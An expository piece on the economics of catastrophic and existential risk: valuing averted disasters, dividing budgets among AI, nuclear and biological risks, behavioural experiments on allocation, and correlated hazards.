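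Slides by Martin and Pindyck (2017), *Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes*, give the value of averting each catastrophe when the other six threats are ignored. At η = 2, averting pandemics is worth 12.5% of consumption on this basis, instead of 15.9%. Comparing these lower values with the costs of averting each catastrophe happens to identify exactly the right ones to avert at both levels of risk aversion.

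The choice also depends on the rate of time preference, δ. At η = 2, the rule and these inputs imply averting all seven catastrophes if δ is zero, five at 2%, four at 5% (pandemics, nuclear terrorism, floods and storms) and only pandemics at 8%. Rare disasters are mostly a problem for the distant future, so more impatient people will pay less to prevent them.

Martin and Pindyck stress that their inputs are rough. Data exist for floods, storms and earthquakes, but the rate for nuclear terrorism is an average of published guesses, which put the chance of an attack within ten years between about 5% and 50%. The cost of preventing pandemics is their own best guess. They leave out nuclear war, asteroids and nanotechnology.

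### Disasters that kill part of the population

The 1918 influenza killed 4% to 5% of people in Europe and the United States but had little effect on survivors' consumption. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019; published in the *Economic Journal* in 2021) models such deaths directly, alongside economic disasters that reduce consumption.

Martin and Pindyck use the value of a statistical life to compare deaths with lost consumption. If 10,000 people would each pay $900 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. That total is the value of a statistical life, and American regulators use roughly this figure. Martin and Pindyck set the value at seven times a person's lifetime consumption. At η = 2, a death is then as bad as an 88% cut in one person's consumption, and a pandemic that kills 5% of people is as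 bad as a 26% cut for everyone.

Their main estimates use η = 3 and a time preference of 5%. If a pandemic strikes every fifty years on average and kills about 4% of people, society should be willing to give up about 10% of consumption forever to end the threat. The figure rises to 18% if pandemics are twice as frequent and economic disasters are also worse. About a third of it comes from the background risk of economic disasters. Even without that third, willingness to pay in the United States in 2018 was around $1 trillion a year, while the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion.

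These are upper limits on what society should spend, and prevention could be much cheaper. They also depend heavily on the value of a statistical life. If each life is valued at seven times lifetime consumption, the American population is worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's output over the next forty years. Martin and Pindyck accept that this overstates what society would pay to save large numbers of lives. With a multiple of two or three, willingness to pay is still 4% to 9%.

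The rule that benefits add no longer holds once deaths are included, so a planner has to calculate welfare separately for each possible policy. Averting both kinds of disaster is still worth less than the sum of the values of averting each one.

Extending this model to extinction by setting the share of people killed to 100% would be a mistake. In a later draft, Martin and Pindyck (2020) defend using the value of a statistical life by arguing that even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. Their formula also assumes that someone inherits a dead person's wealth and benefits from it. Under the formula with η = 2, everyone dying would be no worse than everyone living on an eighth of their present consumption.

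### The dead-anyway effect

Economists have studied the similar question of how much an individual will pay to reduce one risk of death when others remain. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, discuss a forced game of Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun. Removing one bullet lowers the probability of death by 1/6, whether the gun holds one bullet or four. But a rational player should pay more to go from four bullets to three than from one to none. With three bullets left, the player still has an even chance of dying, and money is worth less to them if they die, so the payment is less of a sacrifice. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the "dead-anyway" effect.

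The dead-anyway effect raises willingness to pay for survival. A "high-payment" effect lowers it, because someone who has spent most of their savings feels the loss of each further dollar more. Pratt and Zeckhauser think governments should correct for the dead-anyway effect, since public money comes from everyone and not only from people who are likely to die.

Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, reach the opposite conclusion, that under assumptions they consider reasonable, other risks of death lower what a person will pay to reduce a given risk. The effect can be substantial when the background risks are large but is negligible when they are small. *The Effect of Health Status on Willingness to Pay* (2004) attributes a similar result to a "why bother" effect, meaning there is less point in escaping one danger if another is likely to kill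 you.

The two results are compatible. Removing a bullet always cuts the chance of death by a full sixth because the gun fires only one chamber, but independent diseases can overlap, so someone saved from one may still die of another. Suppose a vaccine lowers someone's chance of dying from one disease by one percentage point, and the person also has a 50% chance of dying of something else. The vaccine then raises the chance of survival by only half a point, which halves its benefit. If money is worthless after death, the 50% risk also halves the expected sacrifice of paying for the vaccine, so the two effects cancel exactly and willingness to pay stays the same. If the person cares about leaving money to a family, the sacrifice falls by less than half and willingness to pay goes down, as Eeckhoudt and Hammitt find.

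*The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) points out that Pratt and Zeckhauser's explanation assumes people cannot buy annuities or life insurance, which would let them move money between futures in which they live and futures in which they die. The assumption is questionable for individuals but safe for humanity, because no insurer could pay out after extinction.

### Why extinction reverses the sign

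At η = 2, society's willingness to pay to avert a catastrophe that reduces consumption is

w_k = h_k / (ρ − the h_i of all the other catastrophes).

For extinction, suppose that each year's value is proportional to consumption and that nothing has value afterwards. Under constant hazards, the willingness to pay to remove source k permanently is

w_k = λ_k / (δ + λ_k + the hazards of all the other sources).

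The other disasters are subtracted in the first denominator and added in the second. This is because people who survive a depression or a flood are poorer and so need protection from the next disaster more, whereas an extinction leaves nobody to protect.

In the standing example with no time preference, removing the biological hazard is worth 26% of consumption forever if the other three hazards remain, and 70% if humanity has already removed the AI hazard. In the two-period example, by contrast, dealing with one disaster lowered the value of averting the other from 40% to 33%. Willingness to pay to remove extinction hazards also adds up exactly. Removing the AI hazard is worth 63% of consumption, removing the biological hazard 26%, and removing both 89%.

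The extinction formula already includes a form of the dead-anyway effect. A higher background hazard means humanity will probably pay the tax for less time, so the sacrifice is smaller. This offsets only part of the fall in the benefit, because background risk counts roughly twice against a permanent cut.

The difference between 26% and 70% depends on people caring about the distant future. With a time preference of 2% a year, removing the biological hazard is worth 2.3% of consumption if AI remains a danger and 2.4% if it does not. Background extinction risk barely changes this value when people discount the future that heavily.

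### Sources that can do either

Floods, storms, recessions and most terrorist attacks belong in Martin and Pindyck's first model, and a pandemic like that of 1918 belongs in their second. A takeover by a misaligned superintelligence that killed everyone belongs in the extinction model. Nuclear war, engineered disease and AI could each end humanity or cause losses without ending it. AI, for example, might cause only an economic disaster.

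The ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk varies a lot between hazards. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from nuclear war was about one fiftieth of their median probability of a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people. For AI, the ratio was about one sixth.

We can treat a source that only sometimes kills everyone as two sources. If nuclear wars occurred once every two centuries on average and one in 25 killed everyone, they would add 0.02 per century to the extinction hazard, as in the running example. The other 24 in 25 would occur at a rate of 0.48 per century and enter the model as disasters with survivors.

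When η is above 1, Martin and Pindyck's formula assigns negative welfare to every year of life. A model that used it for both extinction and lesser catastrophes would therefore treat extinction, which brings welfare to zero, as an improvement. The usual solution is to add a positive constant to welfare for being alive. The constant cancels out in comparisons between futures that are equally likely to end in extinction, so it does not affect the value of averting floods or recessions.

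In the combined model, extinction risk lowers the value of every protection, since people might not survive to benefit from it. The reduction is small for disasters with survivors. Adding the standing example's total hazard of 0.191 per century lowers the value of averting pandemics in the seven-catastrophe table from 15.9% of consumption to 15.0%. Disasters with survivors raise the value of preventing other losses of consumption, but they lower the value of preventing extinction, because the future it would save would be poorer and people could less easily afford to pay for prevention.

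A higher risk of depressions therefore makes it more valuable to prevent nuclear wars that people would survive and less valuable to prevent those that would kill everyone. Most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors, so the first effect is likely to be larger for people who care mainly about the next few decades. It could easily be smaller for people who give full weight to later centuries, because for them most of the value of preventing nuclear war comes from avoiding extinction.

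## Dividing a fixed budget among several risks

A foundation with $100 million to spend on preventing extinction has to divide it among AI, disease, nuclear war and other risks. In the simplest version of the problem, humanity faces several independent risks in a single period and must survive them all. The chance of surviving is the product of the chances of surviving each risk alone, so the foundation should divide the money to make that product as large as possible. What would happen in later centuries affects how much survival is worth, but it doesn't change which division makes survival most likely.

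Suppose there are two sources of risk, with stand-alone probabilities of 90% and 10%. The chance of surviving both is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, so the total risk is 91%. Removing the larger risk cuts the total to 10%, a fall of 81 percentage points, while removing the smaller one cuts it to 90%, a fall of one point. The larger risk is nine times the smaller, but removing it reduces the total by 81 times as much.

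This happens because removing a source with probability p multiplies the chance of survival by 1/(1 − p), an increase of p/(1 − p). That fraction equals the odds of extinction from the source, which are 9 for the larger risk and 1/9 for the smaller. Removing both risks cuts the total by 91 percentage points, nine more than the sum of the separate cuts, because removing the 10% risk cuts the total by ten points instead of one once the 90% risk is gone.

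Toby Ord covers this subject in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. In a 2025 online discussion, the Princeton philosopher Adam Elga cited the appendix for the point that the best use of money depends on how likely humanity already is to survive each risk. According to Elga, Ord also notes that this likelihood makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero. For example, if two independent risks are 90% and 10%, removing the larger is worth 81 times as much as removing the smaller. If they are 0.9% and 0.1%, the larger is still nine times the smaller, but removing it is worth only 9.07 times as much.

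### Choosing one source to work on

Few people can remove a whole source of risk, and most can work on only one at a time. Jonas Moss, in *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice*, asks which source such a person should choose. Let p be a source's probability and d the number of points by which a career would reduce it. Working on that source raises the chance of surviving it from 1 − p to 1 − p + d and leaves the other chances alone, so it multiplies the overall chance of survival by

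1 + d/(1 − p).

The best career is therefore the one with the largest d/(1 − p).

Moss's example has a 90% risk from AI, 10% from disease and 1% from asteroids. For someone who could reduce the disease and asteroid risks by the same number of percentage points, the rule makes working on disease 10% better, since 0.99/0.90 is 1.1. Working on disease instead of AI would be justified only if that person could reduce the disease risk by at least nine times as many points as the AI risk.

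The rule also works if p and d are uncertain. You can replace each with its expected value, so a one-in-a-million chance of solving the whole AI problem is as good as a guaranteed reduction of one millionth of the AI risk, if everyone agrees how large that risk is. This substitution requires the uncertainty about one source to be independent of uncertainty about the others. A commenter doubted this independence because some factors, such as the chance that civilisation recovers from a collapse, affect several sources at once.

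The expression d/(1 − p) does not depend on the other sources of risk. A further risk that nobody can influence would reduce the value of every career by the same proportion, so the ranking would stay the same.

The bonus for working on a large risk exists only if we measure progress in percentage points of probability rather than in hazard. Survival depends only on the total hazard, so in the standing example, cutting any one risk's hazard for the century by 0.01 raises the chance of survival by 0.83 points. The same cut lowers the risk's stand-alone probability by 0.89 points if the risk is AI and by 0.99 points if it is nuclear. Each point of reduction in AI risk adds more to the chance of survival, which exactly offsets the smaller reduction.

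Whether Moss's bonus applies therefore depends on how the spending reduces risk. If the arrival of superintelligent AI could go wrong in several mutually exclusive ways, ruling out one of them removes a fixed number of percentage points from the risk, and the bonus applies. If a programme instead reduces the hazard by a fixed amount, by making fatal accidents rarer, the size of the original risk doesn't matter.

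### The best split when returns are constant

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, work out how to divide a budget when each dollar spent on a source buys the same number of points. Let s be the chance of surviving a source with no spending, and a its "addressability", the increase in that chance if it received the entire budget. A share v of the budget then gives a survival chance of

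s + av.

They assume that the budget is too small to remove any source completely, so s + a is always less than 1.

The value of improving the odds of surviving a catastrophe depends on how high those odds already are. Suppose two independent catastrophes have survival chances of 4% and 40%, so the chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, although it adds five percentage points instead of forty, because it increases the chance of surviving both to 3.6% rather than 3.2%.

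The next dollar should go wherever it increases survival by the largest proportion. For a source that already has a share v of the budget, the proportional increase is a/(s + av) per unit of budget, or 1/(s/a + v). The ratio s/a is therefore all we need to know about a source before spending begins. Elga and colleagues call this ratio "complacency", because a high value means either that humanity will probably survive the source anyway or that money does little to help. Spending a share v on a source raises its complacency by v.

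The best procedure starts with the source that has the lowest complacency, c = s/a. Once spending has raised it to the level of the next lowest, the two should share further money equally, until they reach the third, and so on. If k sources end up receiving money, each gets

v_i = 1/k + (c̄ − c_i),

where c̄ is the average starting complacency of those k sources. Every other source gets nothing. To find k, sort the sources by complacency and take the largest group in which the formula gives everyone a positive share.

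Suppose the chance of surviving AI is 0.80 and spending the whole budget on it would raise that chance by 0.10, while the chance of surviving disease is 0.88 and the whole budget would raise it by 0.105. Dividing each chance by its possible increase gives a complacency of 8 for AI and 8.38 for disease. The first 38% of the budget should go to AI, which raises its complacency to 8.38, and the remaining 62% should be split equally. AI then receives about 69% of the budget and disease 31%.

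| Division of the budget | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|
| No spending | 70.40% |
| Everything on disease | 78.80% |
| Everything on AI | 79.20% |
| Half each | 79.26% |
| 69% on AI, 31% on disease | 79.30% |

Someone who looked only for the most points per dollar would spend the whole budget on disease. That is the worst way to spend the full amount, but it would still achieve 94% of the possible gain, and an even split would achieve more than 99%. In cases like this one, spending the money at all matters far more than dividing it perfectly.

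Smaller budgets should usually go to a single source of risk. With $10 million instead of $100 million, both addressabilities would be a tenth as large, and the complacencies would be 80 for AI and 83.8 for disease. A budget can raise complacency by at most 1, so AI's would stay below disease's even if AI got all the money, and AI should therefore get the whole budget.

### How people divide the money

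Elga and colleagues also tested whether people divide a budget well. They recruited Americans online and asked each to act as the director of an organisation working to reduce existential risk, with a hypothetical $100 million to divide among three independent risks. The instructions stated the probability of each disaster and how much spending would reduce it. Each participant did six of 120 different tasks. Across the original experiment and two variants, 2,072 people finished and passed an attention check.

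People spread the money too evenly. The measure of spread was entropy, which is 0 if one risk gets everything and 1.10 if each gets a third. Participants averaged 1.03, the entropy of a 50%, 30% and 20% split, while the best allocations averaged 0.83, the entropy of a 68%, 22% and 10% split. Some of this gap may come from averaging, since the comparison appears to use the mean allocation for each task. If half the participants put everything on one risk and half put everything on another, the mean would be an even split between the two, which nobody chose.

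The stronger result is that people gave too little weight to the chance of surviving each risk. Elga and colleagues fitted a model in which people weigh survival chances and addressability separately instead of taking their ratio. In the model, a risk gets more money if its addressability is high and less if its survival chance is high, with an adjustable weight for each factor. The best-fitting weights for participants' allocations were 0.97 for survival chances and 2.39 for addressability, compared with 3.63 and 2.98 for the optimal allocations. Participants therefore gave survival chances about a quarter of the optimal weight, and addressability about four fifths.

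This heuristic model correlated at 0.84 with participants' average allocations, compared with 0.74 for the optimal solution. It also fitted better after a correction for its two adjustable weights. The participants had not simply misread the task as adding up survival chances. Under that reading, the best answer would be to put the whole budget on the most addressable risk, and few allocations looked like that.

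Two other framings did not help. One described how much the money would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster, instead of how much it would reduce the chance of it happening. The other also stated the factor by which the whole budget would multiply the chance of avoiding each disaster, which contains the same information as s/a. The correlation with the optimum fell from 0.74 to 0.52 in both, and the weight on survival chances fell to 0.34 and 0.40. The multiplying factors also seem to have confused people, since 59% failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other versions.

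Elga and colleagues conclude that framing made no significant difference, but some of their tests could not have detected one because they compared average shares. The three shares in each task add up to the whole budget, so their average is one third whatever the instructions. The fitted weights suggest that the new framings made allocations somewhat worse.

Other experiments found the opposite bias. *The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022) reports nine studies with 3,653 people, in which success depended on meeting two independent requirements. If the chances of meeting them are 20% and 40%, raising the 20% by 15 points or the 40% by 30 points gives the same overall chance of 14%. Participants preferred to improve the less likely requirement, even when raising the more likely one by 34 points would have given a higher overall chance of 14.8%. A sample of managers showed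 the same bias in a scenario without numbers.

The two results may not conflict as much as they seem. In the example from Lewis and colleagues, one chance was twice the other, and there was one obvious weak point. The tasks in the budget experiment had three risks and survival chances as low as 1%, so the correct response to a low chance was often extreme. People could favour the weakest point when the difference is small and still not favour it enough when the difference is very large. A third experiment shows a habit that would do harm here. In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, Hong, Fan and Wang (2026) asked 2,640 people which of two customers to target with a promotion, and paid them according to total purchases. When the promotion would help equally with either customer, people tended to choose the one who was already more likely to buy. This choice doesn't change the expected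 total when purchases add up, but it would be a mistake if both customers had to buy. With starting chances of 40% and 80%, raising the 40% to 50% gives a 40% chance that both buy, while raising the 80% to 90% gives only 36%.

Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete ways to divide the budget, each labelled with the total risk that would remain. Lewis and colleagues provide some support for this, as their participants no longer favoured the weaker requirement when the same decision was presented as a choice between two complete gambles. Neither group tested people who set real budgets for preventing extinction.

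*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes an experiment with risks that come one after another. Participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of "extinction", in which case they would lose their accumulated bonus and earn nothing more. Each £0.02 they spent halved the risk in that round. Spending £0.04 therefore cuts a 10% risk to 2.5%, so if any spending is worthwhile at 2.5%, a player should spend about £0.04 more at 10%. Participants spent too much on the small risks and too little on the large ones. They also failed to adjust their spending properly as the game went on, and went extinct more often than they would have under the best strategy.

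### When risks are small

Vasco Grilo objected to the budget experiment because its risks are too large. In the example that Elga posted online, the three disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, so the chance of avoiding all three was less than 0.1%. Grilo thinks the real chance of surviving the near term is close to 100%. In that case, we can add up the reductions in each risk and, if returns don't diminish, spend everything on the risk that falls most per dollar.

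The algebra supports this. If spending reduces two risks r₁ and r₂ by x and y, the chance of survival rises by

(1 − r₂)x + (1 − r₁)y + xy.

When both risks are at most 10%, each bracket is between 0.9 and 1. If x and y are small, the last term is tiny, so the total is close to x + y.

Elga replied by comparing equal reductions in two risks, where s₁ is the chance of surviving the larger risk and s₂ the chance of surviving the smaller one. Reducing the larger risk raises overall survival s₂/s₁ times as much as reducing the smaller one. The advantage is 10% when the survival chances are 90% and 99%, and about 24% when they are 80% and 99%. Elga agreed that the difference is modest when both chances are above 90%.

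Grilo is right that the problem can be treated as additive under most published estimates. At Ord's figures of one in ten for AI and one in 1,000 for nuclear war, a percentage point off the AI risk is worth 11% more than a point off the nuclear risk. If the AI risk were three times as high, which Ord considers quite possible, it would be worth 43% more. Even that difference is much smaller than the uncertainty about how many points a given programme would remove. But people who put the AI risk at 50% or more cannot treat the problem as additive, because for them a point off the AI risk is worth at least twice as much as a point off the nuclear risk.

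### Diminishing returns

Constant returns are the least realistic part of the budget model, as Elga and colleagues acknowledge, because the easiest improvements usually come first. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt argues for a "law of logarithmic returns", under which each doubling of spending in a field brings roughly the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt considers a field with many separate problems whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude, with about as many problems at each level, and where harder problems do not tend to be more valuable. Solving the problems that cost around $10 million each then takes ten times as much money as solving those that cost around $1 million each, for about the same benefit.

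With logarithmic returns, doubling the money already spent on reducing a risk halves the return on the next dollar. This can easily outweigh the product effect, which makes reducing a risk more valuable when the chance of surviving the other risks is higher. If the chance of surviving AI is 90% and the chance of surviving nuclear war is 99%, cutting the AI risk by one percentage point is worth 10% more than cutting the nuclear risk by the same amount. This advantage disappears if AI has already received 10% more money and the two risks are otherwise equally easy to reduce.

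The best way to divide a fixed budget between two risks depends heavily on whether returns diminish. Suppose the chance of surviving AI is 90%, the chance of surviving nuclear war is 99%, and spending the whole budget on either risk would lower it by one percentage point. With constant returns, AI should get everything, because overall survival is the product of the two chances, and adding a point to the smaller one raises the product more. If instead each doubling of spending lowered either risk by the same small number of points, AI should get about 52% and nuclear war about 48%. Diminishing returns matter more than this effect whenever moving the money would change the return per dollar by a larger factor than the ratio of the two survival chances, which is at most 1.11 for risks below 10%.

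Ord's rule divides the world's total spending among sources of risk in proportion to each source's contribution to total risk, if all are equally tractable or nobody knows which are more so. Tractability is how far a risk falls for a given effort. The rule implicitly reflects diminishing returns. *A Critique of The Precipice* criticizes Ord for giving no proof and for crediting the rule to Cotton-Barratt, who had stated it only as a conjecture.

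Ord's rule nearly follows if a 1% increase in spending on any source removes the same percentage of its remaining probability. The next dollar then removes percentage points in proportion to p divided by the money already spent, and each point is worth 1/(1 − p). The returns are equal when the money is divided in proportion to the odds, p/(1 − p), which are almost the same as p for small risks. If the standing example's hazards are what remains after a century's spending, this rule gives AI 63.8% of the money, compared with 61.9% in simple proportion to p, so the product structure changes AI's share by only about two percentage points.

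Differences in tractability have a much larger effect. If a 1% increase in spending cut biological risk by twice the percentage that it cut each of the other risks, AI's share of the budget would fall from 63.8% to 50.7%. *A Critique of The Precipice* argues that such differences are likely, because scientists understand the biology of pandemics fairly well, but nobody has a precise account of how AI might go wrong. Ord's rule describes the world's total spending. An individual donor should try to bring that total closer to the ideal, which could mean giving everything to the most neglected source of risk.

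A budget that comes in equal units, such as teams or defensive systems, is simple to divide even when returns diminish. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) models the chance of surviving a threat as 1 − q^x, the probability that at least one of x independent defences works if each fails with probability q. This chance is zero without any defences, so every threat needs at least one. Each further defence should then go wherever it most increases the logarithm of the survival probability.

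For example, suppose a defence fails half the time against a pandemic and a fifth of the time against a nuclear attack. One defence against each gives a 40% chance of surviving both. A third defence should go to the pandemic, where it multiplies the chance of survival by 1.5 instead of 1.2. A fourth should go to the nuclear attack, where it multiplies the chance by 1.2 instead of 1.17. The chance of surviving both is then 72%. Choosing one defence at a time works here because each further defence against the same threat brings a smaller proportional gain. Martin and Pindyck's planner could not rely on this method because the planner had to avert each catastrophe completely or not at all, and each had its own cost.

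The logarithmic law is least reliable near the beginning and end of a field, and it does not hold if one discovery is worth far more than all the others. AI safety might depend on such a discovery, so extra money could have increasing returns until someone makes it. Multiplying the survival probabilities matters more when a risk is very large. With Moss's figures of 90% for AI and 1% for asteroids, a point off the AI risk is worth 9.9 times as much as a point off the asteroid risk. Under logarithmic returns, AI should therefore receive about ten times as much money, even if each doubling of spending removes the same number of points from either risk.

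## Sources that rise and fall together

The rules for dividing a budget multiply the chances of surviving each source, which is correct only if the sources are independent. A war between great powers could make both nuclear attacks and engineered diseases more likely, so evidence that one is coming would also be evidence about the other.

Even if we know nothing about how the sources are related, we can put limits on the total risk. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the stand-alone probabilities. Facing every source cannot be safer than facing only the most dangerous one, and the total is highest when no two sources would ever strike in the same future. Therefore

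largest p_k ≤ total risk ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K,

and the total also cannot exceed 1. With two sources of 10% each, the possibilities are as follows.

| Relation between the two risks | Total risk | Total after removing one | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full overlap | 10% | 10% | None |
| Independent | 19% | 10% | 9 points |
| Mutually exclusive | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

Full overlap means that both sources would cause extinction in exactly the same futures. Removing only one then achieves nothing, but removing both gains all ten points.

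When risks are small, assuming independence gives a total close to the upper limit, so dependence can lower the total a lot but can hardly raise it. With Ord's estimates, the total lies between 10% and 19.0%, and is 17.8% if the sources are independent. These limits assume that in any extinction, at least one source would have been enough by itself. Two disasters that would cause extinction only in combination need a separate row, and could push the total above the sum of the stand-alone probabilities.

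### Four kinds of dependence

A common cause raises several hazards at once. For example, a war between great powers would raise the hazards from both nuclear weapons and engineered disease, though either disaster could still happen without the other.

A single shock can also trigger several disasters at once. A government facing defeat might order a missile launch and the release of a disease on the same day. If either were enough to kill everyone, stopping only one would not prevent extinction.

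One disaster could also leave its survivors exposed to the next. A pandemic might kill so many people that nobody could maintain a system for cooling the Earth, and the sudden warming that followed could kill the survivors.

Finally, beliefs about two sources can be correlated even if the events are not. Nobody knows whether a few thousand scattered survivors could restart farming. Suppose that nuclear war and disease each have a 19% chance of causing extinction if survivors could not, and a 1% chance if they could. If both answers are equally likely, each source has an average risk of 10%, and the total is 18.2%, instead of the 19% we would get by treating the two 10% risks as independent. Learning the answer would change both estimates, although neither disaster makes the other more likely. It would not make humanity safer unless someone acted on it, whereas preventing a war would.

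### War as a common cause

As an invented example, suppose there is a 30% chance of a war between great powers this century, and that the nuclear and biological risks are independent once we know whether the war happens.

| | With war | Without war | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear extinction | 5% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Biological extinction | 10% | 2% | 4.4% |
| Extinction from either | 14.5% | 2.1% | 5.8% |

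An analyst who knew only the overall risk from each source and assumed they were independent would calculate a total of 5.9%. The error is tiny because the correlation affects the total only by changing the probability that both sources would have caused extinction. The war roughly doubles that probability, but only from 0.07% to 0.15%.

The correlation matters much more for deciding what to do. Preventing the war would cut the total extinction risk by 3.7 percentage points, from 5.8% to 2.1%. Eliminating nuclear extinction risk would cut it by only 1.4 points, and eliminating biological extinction risk by 4.2. A table listing only nuclear and biological risks would not show that preventing the war reduces the total more than eliminating nuclear extinction risk would.

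These reductions overlap. Once the war is ruled out, eliminating the nuclear risk lowers the chance of extinction by only another 0.1 percentage points, and eliminating the biological risk lowers it by another 2. Few policies could prevent war altogether, but each percentage point cut from the chance of war lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.12 points.

Ignoring the correlation also overstates the total risk when the individual risks are large. If each source had a 60% chance of causing extinction during the war and none otherwise, each would have an overall risk of 18%. Assuming independence would give a total of 32.8%, but the correct figure is 25.2%.

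Ord calls a condition like war a "risk factor". In an interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he defined its size as the amount by which total existential risk would fall without it. Ord guessed that eliminating war between great powers would remove about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century, an absolute reduction of one in 60. That would make peace far more important than asteroid defence, although few people concerned with extinction think of diplomacy as work on the problem. Ord also noted that the sizes of risk factors need not add up to the total risk, because removing one can leave less for the next to remove.

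The definition makes risk factors and sources comparable, but it doesn't measure what a given effort would achieve. Ord worried that people would use the concept to justify work they already liked. For example, better education might lower extinction risk slightly, but so many people already support it that another donor would probably achieve more by funding work on a neglected source.

A more detailed estimate comes from a forum post by poppinfresh (2022), *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*. It puts the chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35%, and the chance of a resulting existential disaster at 1% to 2%. More than 99% of the modelled risk comes from weapons not yet invented. If such weapons exist, poppinfresh puts the chance that someone deploys them at 30% to 70% with a war and 5% to 30% without one.

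Calculating how much preventing a war would reduce extinction risk requires an estimate of the risk without war. In the worked example, futures with a war contribute 4.35 percentage points of extinction risk, but preventing the war removes only 3.7. The rest comes from disasters that would have happened without the war.

Even the direction of some effects is unclear. Tension between great powers makes cooperation harder and encourages the development of dangerous weapons, but poppinfresh notes that it could also speed up defensive technology and lead countries to adopt different policies, so they do not all make the same mistake. The model omits these effects because their size is too uncertain, and poppinfresh expects some of its probabilities to change by a factor of ten with more research.

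### Shared frailty and common shocks

Medical statisticians use "frailty" for an unmeasured factor that makes some patients more likely to die than others. In a shared-frailty model, one random number Z multiplies the hazard from every source:

hazard from source k, given Z = Z λ_k(t).

Z has an average of 1, and the sources are independent once Z is known. Z could stand for a common cause, such as how badly governments cooperate, or for uncertainty about how dangerous the world is, and the mathematics is the same either way.

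If Z has an exponential distribution and the hazards are constant, the probability of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + λt) instead of exp(−λt). In the standing example, this lowers the risk over one century from 17.4% to 16.0%, and over ten centuries from 85.2% to 65.6%. The ten-century risk is so much lower because some futures have a very low Z, and humanity usually survives in those. Survival is therefore evidence that Z is low. After ten centuries, the average hazard among the surviving futures has fallen from 0.191 to 0.066 per century, although the hazard within each future has not changed.

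Frailty also reduces the benefit of removing a source. Eliminating the AI hazard lowers the ten-century risk by 24 percentage points, compared with 34 if Z is known to be 1. The reduction is smaller because another source would probably cause extinction anyway when Z is high, and AI probably would not have caused it when Z is low.

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) similarly proposes treating existential risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. Here "hazard" means an external danger rather than a rate, vulnerability is a weakness in society, and exposure is the contact between them. If every source exploited the same vulnerability, halving it would halve every hazard rate. In the standing example, this would reduce the risk over a century from 17.4% to 9.1%, whereas removing the nuclear and biological hazards would reduce it only to 11.4%.

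Probably no vulnerability is shared so widely. Grain reserves would help after a nuclear war or a pandemic but probably not against a misaligned superintelligence. Liu and colleagues also argue that blocking one path to catastrophe might have little or no effect on whether catastrophe happens. That would be true if the paths overlapped almost completely, but in the running example, removing AI eliminates more than half of the risk over one century.

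A different model, which Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin introduced in 1967, describes shocks that trigger more than one disaster. Suppose one kind of shock causes only nuclear extinction, at rate a, another causes only biological extinction, at rate b, and a third would cause both, at rate c. If the shocks arrive independently at constant rates, the probability that nuclear extinction would come after time s and biological extinction after time t is

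exp(−as − bt − c × the larger of s and t).

Suppose purely nuclear shocks occur at rate a, purely biological shocks at rate b, and shocks shared by both sources at rate c. The nuclear hazard alone would be a + c, and the biological hazard alone would be b + c. With both present, the total hazard is a + b + c, because each shared shock counts only once.

Suppose the nuclear hazard is 0.02 per century on its own and the biological hazard is 0.05, with 0.01 of each coming from the same shocks. The total is 0.06, not 0.07, because the shared shocks are counted once. Eliminating the nuclear danger removes 0.01 and eliminating the biological danger removes 0.04, but eliminating both removes the full 0.06. This is more than the sum of the separate reductions because, if only one danger is eliminated, a shared shock can still cause extinction through the other.

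Terrorists could design some pathogens only with the help of AI. Either AI safeguards or biological defences could stop those pathogens, so the reductions in risk from each safeguard alone add up to more than the reduction from both together. Before assigning a value to either safeguard, we need to know whether the two dangers are alternatives or whether each depends on the other.

### Disasters that need two catastrophes

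When extinction requires two things to go wrong, positive correlation between them makes it more likely. If two disasters each have a 1% chance of happening, the chance of both is 0.01% if they are independent and 1% if they always occur together. Likewise, when two safeguards must both fail and each fails 10% of the time, the chance of both failing is 1% if they are independent and up to 10% if they share a weakness. *What are the odds?* (2025) objects to a model of AI risk that represents safety measures as successive layers, arguing that relations between the layers make doom more likely than it first appears.

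Ord was sceptical that double catastrophes contribute much, because multiplying two small probabilities gives a very small one. He considered a one-in-20 chance that extreme climate change occurs and raises some other risk tenfold. If the other risk is extinction from a natural pandemic, which Ord put at one in 10,000, this adds only about one in 22,000 to the total risk. Climate change could matter much more by slightly worsening a large risk. If the strain it puts on governments raised the risks from AI and engineered pandemics a tenth above Ord's estimates, it would add about 1.3 percentage points, a little more than the 0.1% to 1% that Ord suggested for climate change as a risk factor.

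poppinfresh is also sceptical, giving a chance of about one in 10,000, even after a great-power war, that a second disaster finishes off a weakened humanity. The estimate relies on work by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez on a catastrophe that leaves only 800,000 people alive. If they live in 80 groups and each group has a 90% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is 0.9^80, or about one in 4,600.

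Multiplying together each group's chance of dying out assumes that the groups' fates are independent, but a change in the climate would affect all of them at once. If there is a 2% chance of conditions in which no group can grow food, the chance of extinction is at least 2%, however many groups there are.

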